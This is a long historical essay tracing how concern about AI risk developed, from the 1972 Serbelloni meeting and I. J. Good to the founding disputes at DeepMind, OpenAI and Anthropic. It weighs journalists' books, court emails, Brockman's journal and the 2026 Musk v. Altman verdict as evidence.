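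The influence on Bostrom himself is the hardest to measure. He belonged to the list, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and published his 2002 paper on existential risk in a transhumanist journal. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) begins with ceremonial burial and includes both Good and Vinge, so by 2005 he was claiming them as part of his own tradition, but he had already been publishing on superintelligence for seven years. He could have found Good through Vinge, through the list, or in a library. The chain shows that Bostrom worked among people who discussed Vinge's version of Good's idea, but it doesn't show whether he would have missed the idea without them, or which parts of *Superintelligence* were new.

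The chain does weaken the case for choosing between a mainstream and a fringe origin, because I. J. Good appears in both genealogies. Established scientists largely neglected his idea for decades, while transhumanists kept discussing it. Their interest explains the idea's survival better than its origin.

### The Serbelloni meeting

Established researchers had once looked at the danger more closely. In June 1972 ten men, nearly all of them AI researchers, spent five days at the Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como discussing the social effects of their work. Donald Michie, who directed the machine intelligence department at Edinburgh, had organised the meeting with money from the Rockefeller Foundation. John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", spoke there. Powell (2023), in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*, reconstructs the meeting from archives that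 historians hadn't used before.

Michie, who had known Good since they broke codes together during the war, gave the group Good's paper on the ultraintelligent machine. He also gave them a paper by Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist who later became famous for attacking the whole field, but nothing by Wiener. On the first and last days he asked everyone when machines would match adult human intelligence and whether there was a serious risk of an eventual "take-over". The group's list of dangers, much of which could appear in a report on AI safety today, included losing control of systems too complex to understand, machines that disregard human values, tools for "political megalomaniacs", and cut-throat competition between countries.

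They then did almost nothing about it. McCarthy said it was "too early to speculate", and the group's joint statement committed nobody to further work. Powell finds the excuse disingenuous, since they had speculated for days, and thinks they were partly afraid for their funding. Michie had first planned to discuss only threats, but he added benefits while the mathematician James Lighthill was preparing a government review that would recommend moving money away from research like Michie's. The timing fits Powell's explanation, though Michie might also have added benefits because a conference about threats alone seemed lopsided. Michie at least was sincere enough to propose a two-year study and try to hold another meeting in 1974, 1975 and 1976, but he found too little money and too few people who wanted to come.

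The meeting is strong evidence against the claim that fear of AI began among transhumanists, because some of the field's leading researchers attended it nearly twenty years before the Extropians list existed. But it does not show that AI safety descends from those researchers. The summary of their discussions went unpublished, and Powell found only one mention of the meeting by an earlier historian, Margaret Boden, who wrote in 2016 that McCarthy had refused to attend. Boden was also on the AAAI panel of 2008 and 2009, so someone there may have known about Serbelloni. Yet Horvitz and Selman chose the biologists of 1975 as their precedent for scientists taking responsibility for their work.

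Michie later put the questionnaire's questions to 67 British and American computer scientists and published the results in 1973. About forty years later, Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller cited that poll when they ran a survey of their own.

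## Books and journalism on the labs and the movement

Outsiders know the early years of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic mainly through journalists, because the companies keep most of their papers private, whereas the researchers who met at Serbelloni left papers that a historian could read fifty years later. The journalists spoke to the people involved while those people still remembered the events and still had reasons to shape the story.

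### Seven books

*Genius Makers* (2021), by the New York Times reporter Cade Metz, covers the longest period. It follows Hinton from the decades when few researchers believed in neural networks to the years when the largest technology companies competed to hire his students. The danger of AI is a minor theme, discussed mostly in connection with DeepMind. Tom Chivers, a British science writer, had made it his main subject in *The AI Does Not Hate You* (2019), a book about the rationalists, the readers and writers around Overcoming Bias and LessWrong. One of them told him, "I don't expect your children to die of old age," and Chivers spends much of the book deciding whether to believe it.

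Most of the later books are about companies. In *Supremacy* (2024), which won the Financial Times prize for business books, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson argues that Altman and Hassabis both began with high ideals and ended up strengthening Microsoft and Google. Two books about Altman's OpenAI came out on the same day in May 2025: *The Optimist*, by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal, and *Empire of AI*, by Karen Hao, who had reported on the company since 2019. According to Drilled, a climate news outlet, Hao argues that AI companies are building empires, which live by extracting labour, energy, minerals, land and water.

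In *More Everything Forever* (2025), Adam Becker, a science writer with a doctorate in astrophysics, focuses less on any one company. He argues that predictions of superintelligence and of cities on Mars are bad science and give billionaires an excuse for their power. Like Gebru and Torres, he treats people who fear superintelligence and people who long for it as parts of one movement. *The Infinity Machine* (Mallaby, 2026) again has a single hero, Hassabis. In a Spectator review, *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics*, Knowles (2026) calls the book engaging.

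| Book | Central figures | Access | Thesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chivers, 2019 | The rationalists | Visits and interviews | They are odd, but their argument deserves a hearing |
| Metz, 2021 | Hinton and his students | Hundreds of interviews over eight years | A few stubborn researchers were right, and companies bought them |
| Olson, 2024 | Altman and Hassabis | Present and former staff | Big companies absorbed the idealists |
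| Hagey, 2025 | Altman | More than 250 interviews, some with Altman | Altman's optimism and skill at deals made OpenAI |
| Hao, 2025 | OpenAI, and workers and towns that its industry affects | About 260 people, over 90 of them from OpenAI; the company refused to take part | AI companies are empires |
| Becker, 2025 | Billionaires and the thinkers they favour | Interviews and published work | The promised future is implausible and serves the powerful |
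| Mallaby, 2026 | Hassabis | More than thirty hours with Hassabis | A gifted scientist set out to build superintelligence |

### How access shapes a story

A few weeks before Hagey's and Hao's books appeared, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had taken part in only two books, Hagey's and one by the journalist Ashlee Vance. He added that no book would get everything right, especially when some people were "so intent on twisting things". Hao had spent three days at OpenAI's office in 2019 and published a critical profile the next year. The company then would not speak to her for three years.

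Hagey could therefore ask Altman and his family about his childhood and motives. Hao depended on people who would talk against the company's wishes, and such people are more likely to be unhappy with it. But she had more than 90 sources from OpenAI, and they can't all have had the same grievance. The two books are most useful where they agree. Both report, for instance, that two of Altman's senior colleagues supplied the complaints behind his brief dismissal in 2023. Hagey, whom Altman helped, had less reason to include this than Hao, whom he shut out, so its appearance in both books makes it more credible.

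Mallaby had the most access to a single founder. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*, he spent more than thirty hours talking with Hassabis and also interviewed others. The Council employs Mallaby, and its other page on the book, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), advertises "unprecedented access". Digitopoly's *Book review* (2026) calls the book charming and praises its intimate portrayal of how people invented the technology. But Hassabis was recalling DeepMind's founding many years later, and a writer who has spent so many hours with someone may find it harder to doubt him.

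A vivid scene may repeat earlier reporting. The Wire's review of Mallaby, *The People Who Are Building AI Don't Know What They Are Doing*, opens with Hinton at the Royal Society, telling Bostrom that he expects governments or others to turn AI against ordinary people. Bostrom asks why, in that case, Hinton builds it. Raffi Khatchadourian had reported this exchange in the New Yorker in 2015, including Hinton's answer that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". Historians should probably treat the two accounts as one source.

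Anonymous sources make it much harder to count how many independent accounts support a claim. Hao and Hagey both describe meetings that neither attended, sometimes with dialogue, and two books may draw on the same former employee without either writer knowing it. Writers often can't get the story without granting anonymity, because employees of these companies can lose their jobs, or at times valuable shares, for talking.

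The choice of a central figure also determines which events look important. In accounts centred on Hinton, AI safety appears late, as a worry that successful people acquire. Chivers does not centre his book on a company, so he can spend chapters on arguments, but he says little about how money or computing power affected anyone's choices. Olson's pairing of Altman and Hassabis makes a good plot but gives Anthropic a minor role, even though Anthropic's founders led some of the work that made OpenAI's models valuable.

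### A thousandfold error

The best-documented mistake in any of these books is Hao's estimate of water use at a data centre Google had planned in Cerrillos, near Santiago in Chile. Hao wrote that it could use more than a thousand times as much water as the local population of about 88,000. In November 2025, *Empire of AI is wildly misleading* (Masley, 2025) put the figure at about 0.22 times the city's use, which would make Hao's number roughly 4,500 times too high. Hao replied to Masley and sent him her materials, which he thought confirmed his main criticism.

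Hao (2025) then explained the error on her website. She had relied on a Chilean government document that gave residential water use in litres when the figures were in cubic metres (1,000 litres each). After Masley's questions, she and a Chilean collaborator investigated and confirmed the mistake, and Hao thanked Masley. She had already acknowledged the error publicly in November, according to a WIRED article about the dispute republished by Undark (2025).

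This was a good way to handle a correction, though the original figure should have looked wrong. People in cities commonly use 100 to 200 litres a day at home, so a figure a thousand times too low implies that each resident of Cerrillos used less than a glass of water a day. The corrected units don't settle the whole disagreement, because they bring Hao's comparison down to about the amount of water the residents use, which is still four or five times Masley's estimate.

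Masley runs an effective altruism organisation in Washington, and Hao's book harshly criticises effective altruists, so he had a motive to look for errors, but he was right about this one. The Engineering Ethics Blog (2026) reports that the book won a National Book Critics Circle Award but contains numerous factual errors, many of which Masley found. The mistake damages Hao's argument about resource extraction more than her account of OpenAI's offices, which relies on interviews. Masley could catch it only because the figure came from a public document, and readers could not have discovered a similar error in an anonymous source's memory of a meeting.

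### Did fear or ambition found DeepMind?

The best evidence that Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, took the danger seriously is older than any of the books. In June 2011, when the company was less than a year old, he answered written questions for a post on LessWrong. He called AI "my number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered disease close behind. He thought the chance of extinction soon after human-level AI arrived might be 5 or 50 per cent, and that nobody had a good estimate. His 2008 thesis had also discussed the subject. LessWrong's readers were a friendly audience, and Thiel, who supported the Singularity Institute, had invested in DeepMind, so the answer may not have harmed Legg. But it shows what he was willing to say publicly three years before Google bought the company.

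Similar evidence for Hassabis is thinner. He had designed video games as a teenager and taken a doctorate in neuroscience, partly to learn how the brain might guide the design of AI. He spoke about this in 2010 at the Singularity Summit, the institute's annual conference. Metz reports that Hassabis and Legg went there hoping to meet Thiel, and that Hassabis caught Thiel's interest by talking about chess. His later warning to Musk about superintelligent machines is evidence of concern, but it also brought in $5 million. Knowles's review includes a description of the machine Hassabis hopes to make, which would have the place in the cosmos "once ascribed to an all-powerful divinity". He could have that ambition without fearing such a machine.

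Legg had both motives. Such motives are hard for a historian to judge, because someone who only wants to build AGI can also say that careful people should build it first.

The terms of DeepMind's sale to Google are better evidence of the founders' fears about AGI than a speech about responsibility, because the founders may have given up money for them. According to Metz, they insisted that Google never use DeepMind's technology for military purposes and that an independent ethics board oversee any AGI the company produced. He also reports that Facebook would have paid them more. But Hassabis had another reason to refuse Facebook, since he doubted that Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, understood how much AI mattered. An independent board would also have protected the founders' freedom from Google, so they could have demanded one out of fear of AGI or a wish to keep control of it.

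The board achieved very little. Hal Hodson reported in The Economist's magazine *1843* in 2019 that DeepMind and Google had signed an "Ethics and Safety Review Agreement" giving the board authority over any AGI that DeepMind built. Metz and Olson describe a board meeting at SpaceX in 2015 that Musk attended. Musk helped found a competitor, OpenAI, that December, and the board doesn't seem to have met again. Google never published a list of its members.

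DeepMind's founders then spent years trying to gain more independence by other means. Olson reported in the Wall Street Journal in 2021 that they had argued that no single company should control such powerful technology and had sought a legal structure like a nonprofit's, but that Google had ended the talks. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, and put Hassabis in charge of the combined laboratory.

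The military condition is harder to trace. Time reported in August 2024 that about 200 DeepMind employees had signed a letter asking the company to end its contracts with military organisations. In February 2025 Google withdrew a public promise not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms, and Hassabis was one of two executives who signed the announcement. Google had made that promise in 2018, separately from the private terms of 2014. The text of those terms remains secret, so outsiders can't tell whether Google broke a binding commitment, whether the founders released Google from it, or whether it was ever as firm as they remember.

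The merger and the withdrawn promise are public facts. Accounts of the wording of the conditions, the single meeting and the long negotiation come from people who spoke to reporters, most of them anonymously and probably most from DeepMind's side. The outline is credible because several reporters heard compatible stories over a decade. Google's reasons for letting the board lapse are much less clear, because hardly anyone has given Google's side in detail.

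### Why Anthropic's founders left OpenAI

OpenAI announced Dario Amodei's departure on 29 December 2020. It said that it supported the move, and that he and several colleagues planned a project that would probably "focus less on product development and more on research". Anthropic's seven founders included Amodei; his sister Daniela, who had overseen safety and policy at OpenAI; Chris Olah, who studied the inner workings of neural networks; Jack Clark, who ran policy; and Tom Brown, who was named first on the GPT-3 paper.

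The founders have become blunter about why they left OpenAI. In interviews in 2022 and 2023 they spoke mainly of wanting a small group with a shared view of research, who believed that larger models would keep improving but that size alone would not make them safe. In November 2024 Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman that it is "incredibly unproductive to try and argue with someone else's vision". He denied that the group had left over OpenAI's deal with Microsoft or because they disliked commercialisation, and pointed out that he had helped to commercialise GPT-3. He said the question was how to do it. In 2025 he told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that a company's leaders must be trustworthy and sincere, and that working for someone who isn't means contributing to something bad.

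This might be an old grievance that he could at last express, or one that grew as OpenAI became his main competitor. In 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it. If Anthropic's founders signed such agreements, their early politeness is poor evidence of what they thought.

Hao's account is less tidy and gives the 2019 Microsoft deal a large role. She writes that Amodei and others were stunned to learn how much of OpenAI's technology Altman had promised Microsoft in return for its investment. The terms did not match what they had understood from him. They began to doubt his honesty and worried that OpenAI might be unable to stop the release of an unsafe model. Hagey also describes personal friction, especially between the Amodeis and Brockman over who would work on the language models. Hao stresses that Amodei's group had itself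 pushed to make the models much larger, and she thinks Anthropic later differed from OpenAI more in style than in substance.

In the Fortune article *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, Nolan (2026) reports a similar account from several former employees. They said the founders left mainly because OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and were not trustworthy enough to control such a powerful technology. Some added that conflict between Altman and Amodei played a part. Anyone who joined Anthropic after 2021 would have learned this from the founders or from their colleagues, so these accounts may not be independent of the official one. The same problem applies to Hao's sources if they include people who left with Amodei.

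There is some evidence that control mattered as well. In October 2025, Musk's lawyers questioned Sutskever under oath about Amodei's earlier demand to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting it. Sutskever had been Amodei's colleague and sometimes his rival, and he was recalling events from about five years earlier, but he had no obvious reason to help Altman or Musk with this detail.

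| Explanation | Evidence for it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | The founders, Nolan's sources, and the jobs several founders had held | Other safety researchers stayed, and the group had itself pushed to build larger models |
| Commercial direction | OpenAI's 2020 statement and Hao on the Microsoft deal | Amodei denies it, and Anthropic became a large business |
| Distrust of Altman | Hao, Nolan's sources and Amodei's later remarks | Much of it may come from people on Amodei's side |
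| Control | Sutskever's testimony and Amodei's remark about someone else's vision | A wish for control could itself come from concern about safety |

Objection to commerce in itself is the weakest explanation for why Anthropic's founders left OpenAI. Amodei had helped to sell GPT-3 before he left. Anthropic also reported revenue of $17.0 billion for the third quarter of 2026, though that doesn't prove what its founders wanted in 2020. Distrust of Altman is the best supported explanation, but the Microsoft deal shows why it is hard to separate from the others. A researcher who expects models to be dangerous needs to know that someone can stop their release. If the chief executive has promised the models to an investor, and seems not to have been frank about it, the researcher's complaint involves safety, commerce, trust and control together.

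People who worried about safety drew different conclusions. Christiano left OpenAI at about the same time and started a separate nonprofit. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher from DeepMind, joined OpenAI in early 2021 to lead its alignment work and stayed for more than three years. A well-informed person with similar fears could therefore still think OpenAI worth joining in 2020.

### How Anthropic describes itself

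Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public in October 2026. The cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's public purpose as "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity" and does not mention OpenAI or any quarrel. The passage from the founders' letter that Anthropic displays on its website for the share sale is also about the future, and promises faster science, economic growth and cures for disease if people manage AI well.

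The voting arrangements are more informative about control. A trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic elects most of the board, and a single share held by the seven founders' company carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on most other matters. Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who writes about AI risk, concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely and, together with the employees, can overrule the trust. People might well design something like this because they had watched a chief executive make promises they distrusted, or simply because they wanted to stay in charge.

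Readers also disagree about how frankly the filing treats danger. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, calls its warnings the wildest in the history of such filings. Its risk section has about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. Mowshowitz complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and that Anthropic is trying to sound like a normal company. Both can be right, since most of the section concerns other risks. Its length is poor evidence of sincerity, because companies list every danger they can think of in case investors sue over one they left out.

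Anthropic's favourite evidence of its own sincerity is its decision to delay releasing Claude. Singh (2026) retells the story in *Anthropic*, a profile in the Indian magazine Open. In the summer of 2022 the company had about 50 people and a working chatbot, Claude. Some employees feared that releasing it would make other companies hurry, and Amodei held it back. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, and Anthropic formally introduced Claude the following March. Amodei later told Time, "I suspect it was the right thing to do." The dates are public, and the delay probably hurt Anthropic's business a great deal. But there is only the company's word for why it waited, and a small start-up might also have hesitated because it lacked the computers and staff to serve millions of users.

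By the time Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, some of its former allies had turned against it. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". More than 100 people protested outside its headquarters, among them a researcher who had resigned in September. A spokesperson answered that the company remained true to its vision. The spokesperson and the critics who accuse Anthropic of betraying its founding principles both assume that the founders meant those principles in 2021. Hao's account doesn't need that assumption, because she describes the people who left OpenAI as already wanting to build much the same thing as the people who stayed.

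## Court records and the founding of OpenAI

Historians have many of the emails in which Altman, Musk, Brockman and Sutskever discussed starting OpenAI, because Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024, first in a California state court and then in a federal one. Before a US civil trial, each side can make the other hand over relevant documents, which in *Musk v. Altman* included emails, text messages and Brockman's private journal. Musk's lawyers attached some of these to their filings, and OpenAI published others in its own defence. Historians have hardly any of the emails in which Anthropic's founders discussed leaving OpenAI.

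The founders wrote most of these documents years before anyone sued, so the lawsuit can't have influenced what they wrote. But they were often trying to persuade one another, and for much of the time the others needed Musk's money.

### The emails of 2015

On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and thought it almost certainly could not. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that Y Combinator start a "Manhattan Project for AI". A nonprofit of some kind would hold the technology for the world, and the researchers would earn as much as employees of a successful start-up. Musk replied two hours later that this was "Probably worth a conversation".

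Altman implies a concern for safety here, since nobody would think of stopping a technology that seemed harmless, but he doesn't state it. He names Google without explaining why Google would be worse than anyone else.

Altman's email of 24 June has more about safety. The project would build the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", which he thought the safest kind of future, and safety would be "a first-class requirement". Where it wasn't obvious how to use the technology for the good of the world, five people would decide: Musk, Altman, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who funds effective altruist causes. The researchers' pay would not depend on what they built, which he hoped would remove some conflicts of interest. He also suggested holding back a public letter about regulation until the project was under way.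 Musk replied, "Agree on all."

In November Altman added that the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. At this stage, the founders' plan for safety was mostly about who would have the final say. Three weeks before OpenAI announced its nonprofit structure, Musk replied that the structure did not seem optimal and that an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better.

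In its founding announcement, OpenAI promised to benefit "humanity as a whole", free from any need to make money. Musk sent Altman a draft of the opening and wrote that the whole point of the release was "to attract top talent". The founders may have believed their mission statement, but they also knew it would help them hire people whom Google could pay more.

Openness also served partly as a recruiting tool. In January 2016 someone whose name is blacked out warned Musk that giving AI away could be dangerous, and sent him an essay by Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog was popular with LessWrong's readers. Sutskever took seriously the essay's main scenario, a "hard takeoff" in which an AI improves so fast that nobody can respond. Publishing everything would help an unscrupulous builder create such an AI. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as AI drew nearer, although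 sharing everything was the right strategy for now "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied, "Yup." The exchange is rare written evidence of an argument passing from the rationalist blogs to the head of research at a leading lab.

### The price of competing with DeepMind

Brockman's first draft of the announcement put OpenAI's funding at $100 million. Musk thought that would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending, and told him to announce a commitment of $1 billion. "I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide," he wrote. He gave about $38 million, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), although he put the total at $44 million in an earlier filing. Most of the other donors gave less. In Brockman's notes from late 2017, Musk complains that he had not expected to provide 70 per cent of the cash.

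Much of the early correspondence is about pay. On the day of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to everyone on the team, and he proposed raising each salary by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. In February 2016 Musk told Brockman to spend whatever it took, because otherwise "we will get whipped by Deepmind". He wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and described its philosophy as "one mind to rule the world". He feared what DeepMind would do with AGI, and he also clearly hated losing.

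By 2017 the cost of hardware was a bigger problem for OpenAI than salaries. Sutskever wrote that July that it should be possible to build AGI with less than $10 billion of hardware, a sum far beyond anything donors had offered. The next day Brockman told Shivon Zilis, Musk's liaison to OpenAI, that Musk thought a nonprofit had been the right choice early on but "may not be the right one now". Zilis later joined OpenAI's board and had children with Musk. In August an OpenAI program beat the best professional players at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2. Musk called this "the triggering event" for OpenAI's next step.

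### The "AGI dictatorship" email

The planned next step was a public benefit corporation, which can make profits but must also pursue a stated public purpose. The founders called it a "b-corp". Musk's wealth manager registered one as Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies on 15 September 2017. OpenAI (2024) published the registration and many of the emails in a post called *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*.

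Two days before the registration, Musk had proposed that he have the right to appoint four directors, with Altman, Brockman and Sutskever holding three seats. He wrote that he would control the company at first but that "this will change quickly", because the board would grow to twelve or sixteen people and his share of the votes would fall to about a quarter. But each new member would need the approval of all but one of the existing directors, so Musk's four appointees could have kept the board at seven for as long as he liked. He said he would not appoint all four immediately, and he may never have meant to block new members, but the promise to give up control depended on his goodwill.

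On 20 September Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts", which he and Brockman had signed. They told Musk that his structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They wrote that he had said he did not want such control, but had shown in the negotiations that it was extremely important to him. They described OpenAI's goal as "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Hassabis might create one, and thought it was a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator.

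They were almost as frank with Altman. They wrote that they could not fully trust his judgement because they did not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and his stated reasons kept changing. They asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it fitted with his political goals. They also admitted that the prospect of a financial return within two or three years had driven their own decisions and kept them quiet about control. They had nothing obvious to gain from that admission, which makes the email unusually good evidence.

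Musk answered nine minutes later that this was "the final straw". He said they could leave or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, and that he would stop funding it until they had firmly committed to stay. Fortune (2025) reported that Musk used this reply in court to show that he had objected to abandoning the nonprofit. OpenAI published it as proof that he walked away when he couldn't have control. The dates favour OpenAI's reading, because a week earlier Musk had been setting terms for a for-profit company. But Musk did make his future donations conditional on OpenAI remaining a nonprofit, so what the others told him afterwards matters. Altman replied that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!"

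### Brockman's journal

Brockman's private notes of 6 November 2017 became Musk's best evidence that such assurances were false. According to index.vn's *OpenAI president's private journal entries read aloud in Elon Musk lawsuit*, the journal entered the case under seal in October 2025 and became public in January 2026. Musk's lawyers quoted short passages from it. OpenAI then printed longer extracts in *The truth Elon left out* (2026) and accused him of cherry-picking.

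After a breakfast with Sutskever, Brockman wrote that the "conclusion is we truly want the b-corp" and that it wasn't clear how they would get there. OpenAI also quotes a list from the same entry that ranks a b-corp with suitable controls first, a well-funded nonprofit second, and leaving to start something new third.

Another passage looks better in full than it did in Musk's filing. Brockman wrote that they "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because if they started a b-corp three months later "then it was a lie". Read on its own, the passage shows Brockman deciding not to make a promise he might break. OpenAI says that he and Sutskever never accepted Musk's terms for committing.

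The fuller text helps less with a third passage. Brockman wrote that he could not see OpenAI becoming a for-profit "without a very nasty fight", and that Musk's story would "correctly" be that they had not been honest with him about still wanting a for-profit without him. A few lines earlier, in an extract that OpenAI chose to print, Brockman wrote that "the true answer is that we want him out".

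In January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to end the case before trial, partly because of these notes. *Are diary entries of Greg Brockman for OpenAI Elon Musk's best evidence* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) quotes her as writing that the notes "could be read to suggest that Brockman intended to deceive". At that stage a judge asks only whether a reasonable jury could agree with the person suing, so she was not ruling that Brockman had deceived anyone.

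In the most quoted line, Brockman writes that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from him". He explains that he means converting to a b-corp without Musk, which would be "pretty morally bankrupt". TechCrunch's *How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman* connects these entries with a plan Brockman and Sutskever had discussed to remove Musk from the board. They didn't carry it out, and Musk resigned in February 2018. A year later OpenAI created a for-profit arm that capped its investors' returns. Altman sent Musk the announcement in advance, and Musk asked only that it make clear he had no financial interest. OpenAI says it offered him shares several times. The court dispute was roughly about whether this amounted to converting without him.

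The journal may be less awkward for Brockman than an email he sent Musk on 31 January 2018, in which he said that OpenAI should "Try our best to remain a non-profit". He had ranked that option second less than three months earlier. But he also reported in the email that people were much keener to invest than to donate, and that Altman was working on a new way to raise money. PC Gamer's *I read every document in the Musk vs Altman case* contrasts the journal with a message of 11 February, in which Zilis told Musk that OpenAI's leaders had not decided whether to remain a nonprofit. She may have been right, since Brockman had a preference but did not know whether he could achieve it.

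The journal is also the best evidence about personal wealth as a motive. In 2017 Brockman wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" At the trial he testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). But nobody has published a comparable journal by Altman, Musk or Sutskever, so Brockman may look more calculating than the others only because he wrote his thoughts down.

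### Cut quotations and faulty copies

Both sides shortened quotations in ways that helped them:

| Who quoted it | Words quoted | What the fuller text adds |
|---|---|---|
| Musk's lawyers | Musk wanted an "essentially [a] philanthropic endeavor" | He was asking how to turn the nonprofit into one that was also "B-corp or C-corp or something" |
| Musk's lawyers | Brockman and Sutskever "truly want the [for-profit] b-corp" | Brockman did not know how they would get there |
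| OpenAI | Musk would "unequivocally have initial control of the company" | He expected this to "change quickly" |
| OpenAI | In 2015 Musk thought "the structure doesn't seem optimal" | He objected in particular to combining a nonprofit salary with Y Combinator stock |

OpenAI did print Musk's two emails in full below its summaries, so a careful reader could notice what was missing.

Even full copies sometimes differ. In the court's copy of "Honest Thoughts", Sutskever writes that he and Brockman had been considering their final commitment "given the non-solicit agreement", a promise not to recruit colleagues away. OpenAI's version has "(even the non-solicit agreement)". The first wording makes the agreement a reason to think harder about committing, while the second suggests that they had been ready to accept even that. A misreading is more likely than a deliberate change, because "given"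 and "(even" look so alike, but it isn't clear which copy is wrong.

OpenAI's version also gives the same time, 2:17 pm on 20 September, for Musk's reply, his follow-up and Altman's declaration of enthusiasm. The court's copies put the follow-up at 3:08 and Altman's message at 9:17 the next morning. The difference matters a little because it means Altman had time to consider what his donor wanted to hear before writing.

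Someone used an AI to transcribe the emails in the court's files and put them in a readable order, and at first told readers to check the originals before quoting anything. One reader objected that mistakes spread when people pass on a warning instead of checking. The compiler later compared every email with its source and reported that the AI had corrected one of Altman's typos and left out one email from a tangled thread. That is probably more accurate than most people would be by hand, but an omission is worse for a historian than a misspelling because readers can't see that anything is missing.

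### The trial and the verdict

The trial began in Oakland in late April 2026. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, told the jury that the defendants "stole a charity", and Musk testified that his donations were "essentially free funding" for what had become a business worth $800 billion. Legum's *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk* (2026) quotes both, though his newsletter is openly hostile to Musk. Molo compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over the building and sold the Picassos. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* reports that Musk also told the jury he left after his co-founders decided on a for-profit and would not give him a fair share of it, which is a complaint about his treatment as much as about the charity.

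OpenAI said that Musk had agreed to a for-profit in 2017, left because he couldn't control it, and sued only after starting a competitor. Brockman testified that no one person should have "full and absolute control over OpenAI". According to PBS News' *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, the company's leaders also said that Musk had known about their plans all along. OpenAI has published no records from the time to support some of its claims about Musk, such as that he said he wanted $80 billion for a city on Mars and talked about his children controlling AGI.

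The court did not examine whether anyone was right to fear AGI. When Molo asked what his witness Russell could testify about, the judge replied that existential risk was outside the scope of the trial.

On 18 May, after three weeks of testimony and about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge agreed and dismissed his claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment as untimely, along with his claim that Microsoft had helped. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, notes that the time limit was three years and that the jury did not rule on the merits. The jurors answered only the timing questions on their verdict form, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). Neither they nor the judge decided whether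 OpenAI had betrayed its founding mission.

Musk nevertheless wrote that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves "by stealing a charity" and that the only question was when they did it. The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* quotes his promise to take the case to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The judge said there was substantial evidence for the jury's finding, and appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact. As of early December 2026, the press does not seem to have reported that Musk had filed the appeal. The Decoder's headline describes him as already appealing, but the article reports only that he announced he would.

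### Testimony about Altman's dismissal

The lawsuit also produced evidence about November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and took him back within days. The directors had said only that he was not consistently candid with them, and some outsiders guessed that an advance in AI had frightened them. In October 2025, Sutskever, who was a director at the time of the dismissal, testified under oath that he had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying and of setting executives against one another. MLex's *OpenAI co-founder must produce 'Brockman memo,' in US discovery win for Musk* (2025) reported that the judge also ordered Sutskever to hand over a separate memo about Brockman, which the board had reviewed before the dismissal. Hagey and Hao had already told much of this story, partly from unnamed sources. The testimony added a named witness and made long-standing distrust a better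 explanation than sudden alarm. But Sutskever had relied heavily on what Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, told him, so his testimony is better evidence of why the directors acted than of what Altman had done.

### Which motives the documents support

Lawyers on each side asked for the documents they expected to be useful, and much of what they obtained remains sealed or blacked out. Some important conversations left no document at all. In December 2018 Altman told Musk that he had thoughts on fundraising and hardware but would "prefer not to put either of those in email", and suggested talking in person. A subject's absence from the emails is therefore weak evidence that the founders never discussed it.

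The emails most strongly support rivalry with Google as the motive for founding OpenAI. Altman gave it as the reason for his proposal in May 2015. Musk was still comparing OpenAI with DeepMind in December 2018, when he gave OpenAI a zero per cent chance of being relevant without dramatic change. Altman made his proposal, and Musk agreed to it, before July 2015, the most likely date of Musk's quarrel with Page.

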